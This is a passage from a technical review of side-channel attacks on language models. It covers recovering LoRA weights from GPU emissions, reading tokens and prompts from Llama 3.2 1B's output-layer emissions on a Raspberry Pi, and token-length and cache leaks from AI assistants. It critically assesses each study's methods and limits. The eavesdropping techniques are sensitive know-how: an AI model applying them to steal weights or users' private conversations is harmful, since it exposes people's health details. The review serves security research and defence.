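In Llama 3.2 1B, the query matrix in each block has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 32,768 numbers. Applying the same technique to the query, key and value matrices in all 16 blocks adds about 1.2 million numbers, roughly a thousandth of the model's size. The attacker has to steal only these added numbers, because anyone can download the rest of the model.

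This makes the task much smaller. At five minutes per number, 1.2 million numbers would take 11 years on one computer, or about six weeks on 100. The argument is also relevant to attacks that place a probe close to the chip, which need far fewer traces.

It doesn't remove the other obstacles, however. Horvath and colleagues tested weights in the model's ordinary query, key and value matrices and did not try to recover a LoRA update. Developers often merge the update into the model before deploying it, which slightly changes almost every weight in the affected matrices, so the paper's statement that LoRA changes only a small subset of the weights isn't quite accurate. An attacker could, in principle, calculate the whole update for a matrix from eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of the merged version, but the changes are small, and an equally small error in the recovered weights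 could spoil the result.

If the developer keeps B and A separate, the card multiplies by them in additional steps. The attacker would then have to find these steps in the trace and recover A before B, because the results from A are the inputs to B. Whether the update is separate or merged, the attacker still can't control the individual inputs. Knowing the original model should help with a merged update, since most of the new weights will be close to the public ones, which leaves fewer values to try, but nobody has yet shown that this is enough.

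### Data-centre accelerators

Researchers have also begun to measure the data-centre processors that run the largest language models. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the signal at the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 as it ran each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier given five seconds of this signal distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current on the same type of card to detect training hidden behind declared inference.

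Neither study tried to recover tokens or weights. Counting tokens from the cable seems plausible, at least when a card serves one user. A pass through a large model often takes tens of milliseconds, and the signal that Gargiulo and Kulp found, most of it below 20 kHz, can show changes lasting a fraction of a millisecond. Weights would be much harder to recover, because a processor updates its registers within about a nanosecond, far too quickly for the change to get past the card's capacitors.

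Reading weights would therefore probably require a probe near the chip. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect that their method would also work on data-centre processors, though they did not test this. They expect it to take more effort there, because a large model keeps many more multiprocessors busy and the attacker might need several probes. An H200 has 132 multiprocessors, compared with the eight active ones on the Jetson Orin Nano.

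*Gabriel Kulp*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, describes a data-centre processor with an electromagnetic probe near the chip and an oscilloscope on the power supply. The project's aims include recovering prompts, answers and weights, but the page reports no results. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have recovered any of the three from a data-centre processor's electromagnetic emissions.

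## Recovering the words a language model generates on a small computer

Researchers have come closer to recovering text from small computers, whose processors do far less at once than those in a data centre. Much of this work began when researchers shifted their target from the model to its users. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, argue that an eavesdropper often needs only one fact about a user's data. For example, someone who wants to know whether a patient has a certain disease doesn't need the rest of the medical report.

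### From stealing models to reading what people do with them

Earlier attacks on a network's inputs mostly tried to reconstruct an image pixel by pixel. Many required the network's weights or details of the hardware, and most worked only on simple pictures of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to read a single property of the image, such as "dog", directly from the trace. Their method, ScaAR, requires a similar device for profiling but not the victim network's weights. In their example, a phone labels the photos stored on it, and an antenna hidden near the locked phone might reveal what the photos show.

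They tested the method on a ZCU104, a development board with a programmable chip that they used as a neural network accelerator, and on a Raspberry Pi 3 slowed to 600 MHz. In each experiment they recorded 10,000 to 13,000 traces, one per image, and kept a tenth for testing. Every image belonged to one of ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Device | Victim network | Images | Class correctly identified |
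|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.8% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% |
| ZCU104 | LeNet5 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74.5% |
| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | Photographs (ImageNet-10) | 64.5% |
| ZCU104 | Simple five-layer network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45.6% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% |

The Raspberry Pi result is surprisingly good. LeNet5 itself classified only 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the emissions seem to have revealed an image's class more reliably than the network's own output did. This is possible in principle because the trace reflects every stage of the calculation. But if the researchers recorded all the images of one class in a row, slow changes in temperature or background noise could also have revealed the class, and the paper doesn't state the recording order. A control experiment makes this explanation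 less likely for the ZCU104. When the victim network was untrained, the attack could no longer distinguish the digits, even though any equipment drift would still have been present.

Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, reconstructed whole images from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small neural network accelerator.

Liu and colleagues also made a first attempt to recover a language model's output. They ran Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on a Raspberry Pi 5 using llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary processors. Longer answers produced longer traces, which revealed the number of tokens. The researchers then compared two answers to the same prompt, "Happiness" and "Sadness", which begin with the tokens "H" and "Sad". They examined the pass after the first token, when that token is part of the model's input. The t-value exceeded 4.5,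 so the two tokens produced different traces on average.

This doesn't mean that anyone could identify a token from a single trace. Liu and colleagues didn't try to recover words, and they slowed the processor to 300 MHz to suit their oscilloscope, which still couldn't store a complete trace.

### Why the output layer leaks

Two members of this group, Zhuoran Liu and Lejla Batina, continued this work with Najeh Alhalawani and Gunes Acar. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, again with llama.cpp, and placed a magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, opposite the processor. They looked for words in the emissions of the output layer, which multiplies the changing hidden state h by the fixed matrix W.

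W has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, and each row contains 2,048 weights, one for every number in h. To score a token, the processor multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the products. It repeats this for every row with the same h, so each number in h is multiplied 128,256 times per pass. If the number is zero, all of its products are zero and leave the running totals unchanged, whereas if it is large, the products vary from row to row and many more bits flip. A difference too small to detect in one multiplication can add up over all 128,256.

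The layer also runs long enough to give a detailed recording, because W contains about a fifth of the model's weights. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, the model uses the same matrix at the start of each pass, but only to look up the row for the latest token. At the end it uses every row, which takes 22.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 running at 1,500 MHz. Alhalawani and colleagues took 11.25 million readings in that time, or one every three clock cycles. Each reading covers about 23 multiplications, so they couldn't observe individual multiplications.

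### Turning the trace into a picture

The researchers first trained neural networks on the raw readings to tell 50 words apart. The networks were right 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Making them larger, up to 1.16 billion parameters, didn't help. When the researchers converted the same readings into pictures and gave them to a standard image-recognition network, accuracy rose to 97.2%.

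The pictures are spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment. To make one, software divides the trace into short windows and calculates

S(τ, f) = |Σ x(n) · w(n − τ) · e^(−2πifn)|²

Here x(n) is the reading at time n, w selects the readings in a window around time τ, and S is the strength of frequency f in that window. Time runs along one side of the picture and frequency along the other, and S determines the brightness of each point.

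Squaring the magnitude discards the exact timing of each wave and keeps only its strength. This matters because small delays are unavoidable on a computer that is also running an operating system. A 100 MHz component of the signal repeats every 10 nanoseconds, so a delay of 5 nanoseconds turns each of its peaks in the raw trace into a trough. The spectrogram hardly changes, whereas a network trained on raw readings has to learn that the two versions are equivalent.

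The picture, at 256 by 256 pixels, also has about 170 times fewer values than the trace. Each column covers 88 microseconds, during which the processor multiplies about 500 rows of W by the same hidden state. The picture therefore averages over many multiplications, which probably reduces noise and brings out the part of the signal they share.

The spectrogram explains only part of the jump to 97.2%. The successful network, ResNet-18, was trained to recognise ordinary photographs before the researchers adapted it to the traces. They tested the effect of this pretraining in a smaller trial with 30 words, where random guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

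| Picture | Network | Correct word out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | ResNet-18, pretrained on photographs | 98.3% |
| Spectrogram | Similar type of network, trained from scratch | 22.2% |
| Spectrogram | Vision transformer, pretrained on pictures with captions | 7.3% |
| Wavelet picture | ResNet-18, pretrained on photographs | 53.7% |

Without pretraining, most of the advantage disappears. The networks that received raw readings had no comparable pretraining, so the gap between 6% and 97.2% reflects both the picture and the pretraining. *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification* (2020) found a similar benefit for sound: networks pretrained on photographs could match the best results in classifying audio spectrograms, even though spectrograms look nothing like photographs. The networks have presumably learned to detect edges, stripes and textures, which occur in both.

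The wavelet picture uses long windows for low frequencies and short ones for high frequencies. That should make it better at showing brief events, so its poor result suggests that the useful signal is spread over longer periods. Some differences between networks are harder to interpret. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, scored 97.7% on spectrograms 224 pixels wide but only 67.6% on those 256 pixels wide. Such a small change can't have removed that much information, so chance in training probably played a part.

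To locate the information in the spectrogram, Alhalawani and colleagues divided it into 36 tiles and hid one at a time. Hiding a tile at the beginning or end of the output layer made little difference, but hiding a single tile in the middle third, at frequencies below 150 MHz, could reduce accuracy almost to zero. A second method, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's decision, identified the same region. The researchers conclude that the processor does preparatory work and loads weights in the first part of the recording, multiplies W by h in the middle, and converts the results to another number format in the last part.

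This explanation is probably incomplete. W takes up roughly 200 megabytes, far more than the processor can keep in its fast internal memory, so the processor must alternate between loading and multiplying throughout the layer. Multiplications should therefore occupy more than the middle third. The tile test shows which part of the picture the network relied on, but other parts may contain information that the network didn't learn to use.

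### Choosing among 50 known words

In the first attack, the trained network picks the best match from a fixed list of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". Alhalawani and colleagues asked the language model to reply with only "hello" followed by one of these words. The word was always the second token, so the researchers knew which pass to examine. They recorded 120,750 traces, 2,415 for each word, and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

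The attack needs many profiling traces but only one trace from the victim for each word it identifies. The table shows how accuracy depends on the number of profiling traces. The last row is for the second attack, which ranks the whole vocabulary.

| Profiling traces per word | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word out of 50 | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
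| Correct token out of 128,256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

An attacker who accepts 89% accuracy needs 12,500 traces in total, which a script can collect without supervision. The number of traces grows with the length of the word list, however. At the same number of traces per word, profiling 10,000 words would take 2.5 million traces, and telling so many words apart would also be harder.

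The classifier assigns every word to one of the 50 it was trained on, even if the word is unfamiliar, just as website recognition with a fixed list does with unfamiliar sites. Alhalawani and colleagues tested three groups of unfamiliar words: medical terms, words that language models use often, and random English words. The classifier was less confident about the common and random words, but its confidence for the medical terms was often as high as for the 50 words.

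The classifier's answer is then wrong, but an attacker who sees high confidence for a word that isn't on the list can still infer that the conversation is about medicine. Even an attacker who accepts the wrong word will usually infer the right topic, because all the medical words on the list suggest it.

The reliability of this inference would depend on the rest of the text. The researchers show the spread of confidence values for each group but don't report how often a threshold would give the right topic. If 5% of the ordinary tokens in a 300-token answer happened to receive high confidence, there would be about 15 false alarms, enough to hide a single medical word. A long answer about an illness would be easier to recognise because it would contain many medical words.

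### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The second attack can recover words that are not on a predefined list. A pretrained image-recognition network, EfficientNet-B0, estimates the 2,048 values of the hidden state from the spectrogram. The attacker then multiplies this estimate by W, which is public, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as the language model does with the real hidden state. With 2,000 profiling traces per word, the correct token had the highest score in 94.3% of cases. Alhalawani and colleagues also used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the user's prompt.

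The 94.3% figure applies to words from the profiling list, for which the task is easier than the size of the vocabulary suggests. A language model does the same calculations every time it receives the same prompt, so each word had exactly one hidden state. The training data therefore contained only 50 different hidden states, and the network only had to reproduce the right one. This is close to choosing among 50 words, which is why the figure is so similar to the 97.2% of the first attack.

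Words absent from profiling are a better test, and Alhalawani and colleagues tried 25 of them. At first, the correct token had a median rank of 1,327 across traces. Two changes to the training improved the median rank considerably.

The first change deals with a component that all the hidden states have in common. The researchers compared hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Different words had an average similarity of about 0.6, so a network could get fairly close to every hidden state by learning the shared part and ignoring the word. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state μ and trained the network on what was left:

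r = h − μ

For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In the experiment, subtracting the average reduced the average similarity between different words to almost zero, while the same word in different prompts still had a similarity of 0.55. The attacker adds μ back before ranking the tokens.

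The second change is to the training objective. Originally, the network was trained only to make its estimate as similar as possible to the true hidden state. In the new version, the researchers multiply each estimate by W during training and reward the network for giving the correct token a higher score than the rest of the vocabulary. They also penalise it for the highest-scoring wrong token.

| Training method | Median rank of an unseen word | Among the top 100 | Bits resolved at the median rank |
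|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,327 | 11.8% | 6.6 |
| Average subtracted | 443 | 28.7% | 8.2 |
| Average subtracted, scored against the whole vocabulary | 54 | 67.0% | 11.2 |

The last column converts the ranks to bits. Someone who knows that the token is among the first 54 still needs log₂ 54, or about 5.8 bits, to identify it. The attack has therefore resolved about 11 of the 17 bits that identify a token, though it resolved fewer for half of the traces.

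For unseen words, the correct token never ranked first, and with the final training method it never reached the top five. The simpler methods put it in the top five in 2.6% to 7.3% of cases, despite much worse median ranks. Training against the whole vocabulary teaches the network to give the 50 profiled words high scores, so they may take up most of the first 50 places whatever the trace contains. An unseen word could then hardly rank higher than 51st. Three versions of this training gave median ranks of 53, 54 and 55, which fits this explanation well.

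If it is correct, removing the profiled words from the list would greatly improve the ranks, but it would also raise doubts about how much the emissions contributed. The highest-ranked tokens for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient", which Alhalawani and colleagues take as evidence that the attack recovers a word's general meaning. A network that ranked health-related words highly whatever the trace might produce a similar list. It would also do better on unseen medical words than on words from other fields, as the attack did. The researchers don't report how such a network would rank the 25 words, so some of the 11 bits may come from knowing the subject in advance.

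### One prompt and probably one board

All 2,415 traces of a given word in the main dataset came from repeating the same calculation. In ordinary use, a word like "cancer" can follow many different sentences, each producing a different hidden state. Alhalawani and colleagues examined this by wording the request in 17 ways. The hidden states for the same word in different prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for different words in the same prompt. The word therefore affects the hidden state more than the prompt's wording does, but not by a wide margin, and all 17 prompts asked for a reply of the same form. The researchers don't report how often the attack identifies the right word when the prompt's wording is new.

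Ordinary text also makes the next word less predictable. The experiment's prompt contained the word the model had to repeat, so the hidden state pointed clearly to one token. When several words would fit, the model usually gives each a probability, and the software picks one at random. Even a perfect copy of the hidden state doesn't reveal that choice. The attacker could look for the chosen token in the next pass, which takes it as input, as Liu and colleagues did with "H" and "Sad".

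It is also doubtful how well the attack would work on another person's machine. Alhalawani and colleagues describe an attacker who profiles one device and then attacks another, but they took their training and test traces from the same collection and report no test on a second board. Studies of encryption show how much this can matter:

- *Same chip or another:* In *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019), a network was more than 99.99% accurate on the device that supplied its training data, but averaged 62% on 30 others.
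- *Overstated efficiency:* *Mind the Portability* concludes that ignoring differences between devices can easily make an attack look ten times as efficient as it is.
- *More boards in training:* Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026), in *s-MDM*, trained a network on one board and succeeded in only 16% of attempts on another board of the same type. After training on two boards, they always succeeded.

Training on more than one Raspberry Pi, as the last result suggests, is inexpensive but may not be enough to recover private words. Sayadi and colleagues still needed 586 traces from the target to find the key after training on two boards, and 109 after training on three. An eavesdropper can't make the victim's model repeat a private word that many times.

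The position of the probe raises a similar problem. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, trained a network on traces from a grid of positions above a chip. This let them profile in one laboratory and attack in another country, where they positioned the probe by eye using a photograph. They attacked encryption on a simple chip running at 10 MHz. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, removing and remounting the equipment reduced accuracy modestly, from 84.4% to 80.0%, but the board was probably the same.

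Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would face differences between recording sessions. They say that profiling over several sessions and under varied conditions would reduce the problem. This is plausible given the work on encryption, but they haven't tested it.

The order of the recordings also matters. If the researchers recorded all the traces of one word before moving on to the next, the network could have learned to recognise slow changes in the equipment instead of the word. They don't say whether they mixed the order of the words. The unsuccessful networks trained on raw readings give some reason for concern. They were right about 6% of the time, and the correct word was among their top five guesses about 30% of the time. Both figures are three times what random guessing would achieve, as you would expect from a network that could only narrow the 50 words down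 to a third of them. Differences between a few recording sessions could produce this pattern, but so could differences between the words.

The tile test suggests otherwise, because a change in temperature or in the probe's position should affect the whole recording, yet the successful network relied on the part recorded during the middle of the output layer. The word itself therefore probably contributes to the signal, but a test on traces from a separate day would be more convincing.

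Fu and colleagues took more precautions in a related experiment with power measurements. Some newer language models compress earlier parts of a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, and the researchers ran one calculation with this block on a programmable chip. They recorded the chip's power traces in random order and tested their method on people whose data they had not used for training. From these traces, they correctly identified which of four private conditions applied for 51 of 64 people, while guessing would get about 16 right. They averaged many repetitions on a chip running at 10 MHz, so the result supports the idea that a model's internal numbers leak but doesn't show that one pass on a fast processor is enough to recover them.

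### Clock speed, alignment and faster processors

Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz. By default, a Raspberry Pi 5 runs at between 1,500 and 2,400 MHz, according to the overclocking website SkatterBencher (2024). At a lower speed, the output layer takes longer to run, so the oscilloscope records more readings of it. Fixing the speed also keeps each pattern in the signal at a constant frequency, whereas DVFS would move the patterns whenever it changed the speed.

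The researchers reply that more specialised equipment could deal with changes in clock speed. A faster oscilloscope would help at 2,400 MHz, but it wouldn't by itself handle a clock that changes during a recording. Such changes may be rare, because a language model keeps the processor busy and the board would normally stay at its highest speed unless it became too hot. An attacker could then profile at 2,400 MHz. The fixed clock is therefore less unrealistic than it seems, though nobody has yet reported the accuracy at full speed.

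The researchers also modified the software to send an electrical signal through one of the board's pins when the output layer began, and used this signal to cut every trace at the same point. A real attacker wouldn't have the signal, so the researchers suggest finding the layer by comparing the recording with known patterns. This seems feasible, because the passes and their 16 blocks of layers are visible in the trace and the output layer always comes last. The spectrogram should also tolerate small timing errors, since each column covers 88 microseconds. But all the reported accuracies are for traces cut with the signal. Software that randomised the order of the multiplications would also make alignment much harder.

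Graphics processors are a greater obstacle. The Raspberry Pi performs about eight of the output layer's multiplications per clock cycle, while a graphics card performs thousands, so each multiplication contributes a much smaller share of the signal. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that higher clock speeds and parallel work could make the attack harder, and they leave graphics processors to future research. Horvath and colleagues needed many repetitions to detect a single weight on a graphics card, but an eavesdropper gets only one trace of each token in a private answer.

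The attack also requires access to the underside of the circuit board. If a Raspberry Pi is in a closed case, an attacker would have to open the case or hide a probe inside it beforehand. Such access is most plausible for devices in public places, which Alhalawani and colleagues cite as a concern, and for devices that an attacker can tamper with before the victim uses them.

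## How incomplete readings become readable text

The attack on the Raspberry Pi typically left dozens of candidates for each word it had not been trained on. That much uncertainty would make the result little use for an encryption key, but people can often understand a sentence with several words missing. An attacker can also use a second language model to fill the gaps, so language models may be especially exposed to eavesdropping.

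### Why fragments may be enough

Identifying a token takes 17 bits if all tokens are equally likely, but in ordinary text they never are. After "She checks her blood sugar every day because of her", most readers expect "diabetes". If the context leaves eight equally likely tokens, the eavesdropper needs only three bits from the signal.

Bayes' rule combines the context with the signal:

P(word | signal, context) ∝ P(word | context) · P(signal | word)

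The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A language model can estimate P(word | context), the probability of the word given the text around it. Profiling supplies P(signal | word), the probability that the word would produce the recorded signal. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and the attacker has narrowed the missing word down to three candidates.

| Candidate | Probability from context | Probability of this signal if the word is right | Product | Final probability |
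|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 94% |
| depression | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 3% |
| dermatitis | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 3% |

On its own, the signal slightly favours "depression", but the context settles the matter.

The same calculation can give the wrong word when the true one is unexpected. If the text said "depression", the signal would have to fit that word almost 48 times as well as "diabetes" for the attacker to recover it. A language model fills gaps with likely words, so it can miss the details an eavesdropper most wants, such as a name or a diagnosis, which are often hard to predict.

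A single recovered word, such as "HIV" or "chemotherapy", can reveal the subject of a conversation even if the rest is lost. It doesn't show whether the user is ill, since they may be asking about a relative or writing an essay.

The hidden state depends on all the preceding text, so an attacker might also use it to recover the prompt without observing the prefill phase.

### Recovering a prompt from one hidden state

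Alhalawani and colleagues tested this idea with the hidden states they had estimated from emissions. A small neural network converted the 2,048 numbers of a hidden state into 48 vectors. T5, a language model that turns one text into another, took these vectors as input in place of words and generated a likely prompt.

Training this system required no recordings, because the weights of Llama 3.2 1B are public. The researchers ran about 2.7 million prompts through the model in software, saved the hidden states, and trained the system on 95% of the pairs of prompts and hidden states. Most of the prompts came from public collections of instructions, conversations, web searches, and medical and legal texts. Another 160,000 came from templates in which one word varied. The researchers left out the 17 phrasings they had used when recording emissions.

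In the test with emissions, the reconstructed prompt contained the correct keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 cases. The reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, a measure of how close the texts are in meaning. One original prompt was an instruction to say only "hello pregnancy", and its reconstruction was an instruction to echo "hello pregnancy" verbatim. Some errors were small, such as "influen" for "influenza", but in another case "sadness" became "sleep".

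The test is easier than it sounds because every prompt included an instruction to repeat the keyword, and the attack used the hidden state from which the model was about to generate it. Finding the keyword in the prompt is therefore largely the same task as identifying the next token, which the researchers had already done with 94.3% accuracy for profiled words. If the test used those 50 words, as seems likely, the 1,024 cases contained at most 50 different prompts.

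The rest of the prompt never changed. An attacker who recovered the token and inserted it into a fixed sentence would probably have scored about as well. The researchers don't report a score for this method, so the 0.82 is hard to interpret. Three of their four published reconstructions also share the wording "Write 'hello ...' once, with no extra words", which looks like one of the generated templates. Leaving out the 17 original phrasings may therefore have made the test only slightly harder.

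A natural prompt would be a much better test. Someone might write three paragraphs about a sister who has stopped taking her tablets, and few of those details would affect the next token. It is unknown whether a noisy estimate of the hidden state would preserve them. Morris and colleagues had earlier reconstructed prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities, but they used exact numbers from the model. A real eavesdropper would have the advantage of being able to combine hundreds of hidden states from a long answer, since each token produces a new one, whereas this experiment used one.

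### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Researchers have tested the reconstruction of ordinary text much more thoroughly with network traffic and processor caches than with electromagnetic emissions. Their attacks show how much a language model can add to incomplete readings.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, observed encrypted traffic from online AI assistants that sent each token as soon as the model generated it. Encryption hides a message's content but not its size, so the researchers could work out how many characters each token had. Many different sentences can have the same token lengths. By their count, English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with one of each.

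To rebuild the text, the researchers trained T5 to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. One version reconstructed the first segment of an answer, roughly its first sentence. Another reconstructed each later segment, using the segment before it as context. They tested the method on 10,000 answers from GPT-4.

| | Topic recovered | Very similar text | Exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 53% | 27% | 13% |
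| Whole answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The method depended heavily on training with answers from the same assistant. When the researchers trained it on general web text instead, it recovered the topic of only 5% of opening segments. On topics missing from the training data, the figure was 28%. The method did better on openings than on whole answers partly because assistants tend to begin with stock phrases, which it could learn.

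The method also worked less well with coarser readings. In tests on real traffic, it recovered the topic of 38% to 53% of openings when tokens arrived separately, but only 18% for a service that sent them in pairs. Most of the companies closed the leak within about a month of hearing from the researchers.

### Recognising a topic without recovering the text

An eavesdropper who only wants to know the subject of a conversation doesn't need to reconstruct the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the size and timing of encrypted messages. They sent 28 language models 100 versions of a question about this topic, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

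McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. They report that these 17 reached 98%, but only 13 do in their table.

Most of the information came from message sizes. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100%, while one using only timing scored 64%. Across all 28 models, timing alone averaged about 71%.

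The researchers also estimate how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project that an attacker could find a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and it depends on very few errors. For Claude 3 Haiku, the projected share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% when the attacker finds 5% of the target conversations to 2.3% when the attacker finds 10%. One false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations causes this drop, so a perfect result in a test of this size is weak evidence about mass surveillance.

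OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft have since introduced protections. *NetEcho* (2025) nevertheless aims to recover whole conversations from traffic. It searches a database of the attacker's own conversations for similar traffic and gives the matches to a language model as examples.

### Tokens from a processor's cache

A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor that holds recently used data. A spy program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses to find out which data another program has used.

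In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method to observe which row of numbers the model looks up at the start of each pass. Each row belongs to one token, so a clean reading identifies the token. But the readings missed some tokens and included others by mistake. Prompt tokens also appeared out of order, because the model looks them up almost simultaneously during prefill.

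The researchers trained one language model to correct the answer, using the fact that real tokens arrive at regular intervals. A second model put the words of the prompt in order, using the reconstructed answer as context. On average, the reconstructed answers matched the originals 94.8% character by character, and the reconstructed prompts matched 82.7%. For prompts of around 200 tokens, the match was only about a third, because longer prompts have far more possible word orders.

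Without the correcting language model, the match for answers fell by 10 percentage points, so most of the text came directly from the cache. Leaving out the language model that ordered the words lowered the match for prompts by 46 points. Filling gaps and ordering known words are therefore different abilities, and an attacker needs the ability to order words mainly for prompts.

Gao and colleagues also tried to guess the prompt from the reconstructed answer alone. The guesses had a 55% character-level match with the original, compared with 76% when the prompt's cache readings were also used. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.915, compared with 0.969 with the readings. Someone who recovers an answer can therefore often infer roughly what the question was.

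*Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) observed the same kind of lookup but did not use a language model to fill the gaps. The spy program had to check tokens one after another before the processor replaced the data in its cache, so it worked best with a list of about 150 to 250 common tokens. It recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English answers from a single observation.

That 40% probably contains much less than 40% of the meaning. The most common tokens are mostly words such as "the" and "and", while the name of an illness is unlikely to be on such a short list. In another experiment, Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80% to 90% of a random API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. The missing characters remain a serious obstacle, because a language model cannot infer random characters from context.

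### Rebuilding text from very weak readings

The cache readings in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) were much less precise. The researchers targeted the step after the model has chosen a token, when software looks up the corresponding piece of text. Their spy program could only detect activity in 64 sections of the cache. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 share each section on average, and other activity adds noise. A classifier correctly identified the token from a single reading less than 1% of the time.

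The researchers therefore sorted the readings into 64 groups and replaced each reading with a symbol for its group, which can carry at most six bits. They then trained a larger version of T5 to translate sequences of symbols into text. Another language model judged that 57% to 87% of the reconstructed answers to general questions meant the same as the originals, depending on the target model and equipment.

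These results show the benefit of using a whole sequence, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers recorded readings for individual tokens and assembled them to match existing texts. When they attacked OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that uses a language model, in live operation, they recovered the meaning of 30% of opening segments, compared with 62% in the comparable test with assembled readings. In a separate test, corrupting 15% of the symbols reduced success from 58% to about 30%.

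"Equivalent in meaning" can also be a generous description. The table shows simplified examples from the two studies led by Weiss.

| Leak | Original subject | Reconstruction | Counted as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lengths | Alcohol harms liver function | Alcohol harms sleep patterns | Yes |
| Token lengths | Foods that help with mental focus | Foods that help with weight loss | Yes |
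| Cache | Symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome | Symptoms of cyanobacteria and fungi | Yes |
| Cache | Moderate beer drinking and heart health | Athletes, eating disorders and heart health | No |

Each reconstruction keeps much of the sentence but changes an important detail. Someone trying to learn a patient's diagnosis would get nothing useful from the third example and might not realize it, because a language model produces fluent text whether or not the signal supports it.

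Similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In the study of token lengths, most survey respondents felt that a reconstruction gave away the subject when it scored above about 0.5. Gao and colleagues calculated similarity with different software and found a threshold of 0.77 in a similar survey. The score of 0.82 for prompts recovered from emissions therefore doesn't mean that 82% of their content was right.

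### What carries over to emissions

The redundancy of text can help an attacker whatever the source of the signal. The emissions attack on the Raspberry Pi resolved about 11 bits for a typical unseen word, though some of those bits may have come from knowing the subject in advance. If six bits per token are enough to recover the general meaning of many answers, the attack looks promising. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have recorded the emissions from a whole natural answer and used a second language model to rebuild it.

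Token lengths and cache lookups depend on the token the model has chosen, but the output layer runs before that choice, on a hidden state that already reflects the model's predictions from the context. A second language model would therefore repeat some of the information in the output layer's signal. It might help less than it does with caches or traffic, though it could still correct noise.

Profiling would have to cover ordinary text too. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss and colleagues came close to their cache attack's best result with 250 specially designed requests or about 7,650 ordinary ones, whereas the attack on emissions used about 2,000 recordings per word. An attacker could collect many labelled recordings from each long answer, but rare words, including many of the sensitive ones, would take much longer to cover.

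The traffic results apply less directly to emissions. The time a processor takes to generate a token doesn't depend on how many characters the token contains, so emissions don't reveal the token lengths that made the traffic attacks so effective. Emissions show the number and timing of passes, but timing alone was much less informative in *Whisper Leak*. On a small computer with one user, the passes may be even more regular than messages from a busy server.

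Inferring the question from the answer should work equally well with emissions, provided the attacker can recover enough of the answer. This may be a more practical way to learn a long prompt than reconstructing it from a single hidden state. A second language model is less reliable for a single sensitive word, because it tends to replace unusual words with common ones. A classifier trained to detect that word would avoid this problem, but it would have to reject the thousands of other words in a normal conversation.

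## Detecting unauthorised work from a machine's emissions

The owner of a machine can use its emissions to check whether someone else is secretly running programs on it. An inspector can use them to check that a data centre is doing only the work it has declared. Both have advantages over an eavesdropper because they can attach a sensor to the machine and need to recognise only a broad type of work. But they have to monitor the machine for months without raising many false alarms.

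### Why cryptocurrency mining has a regular signal

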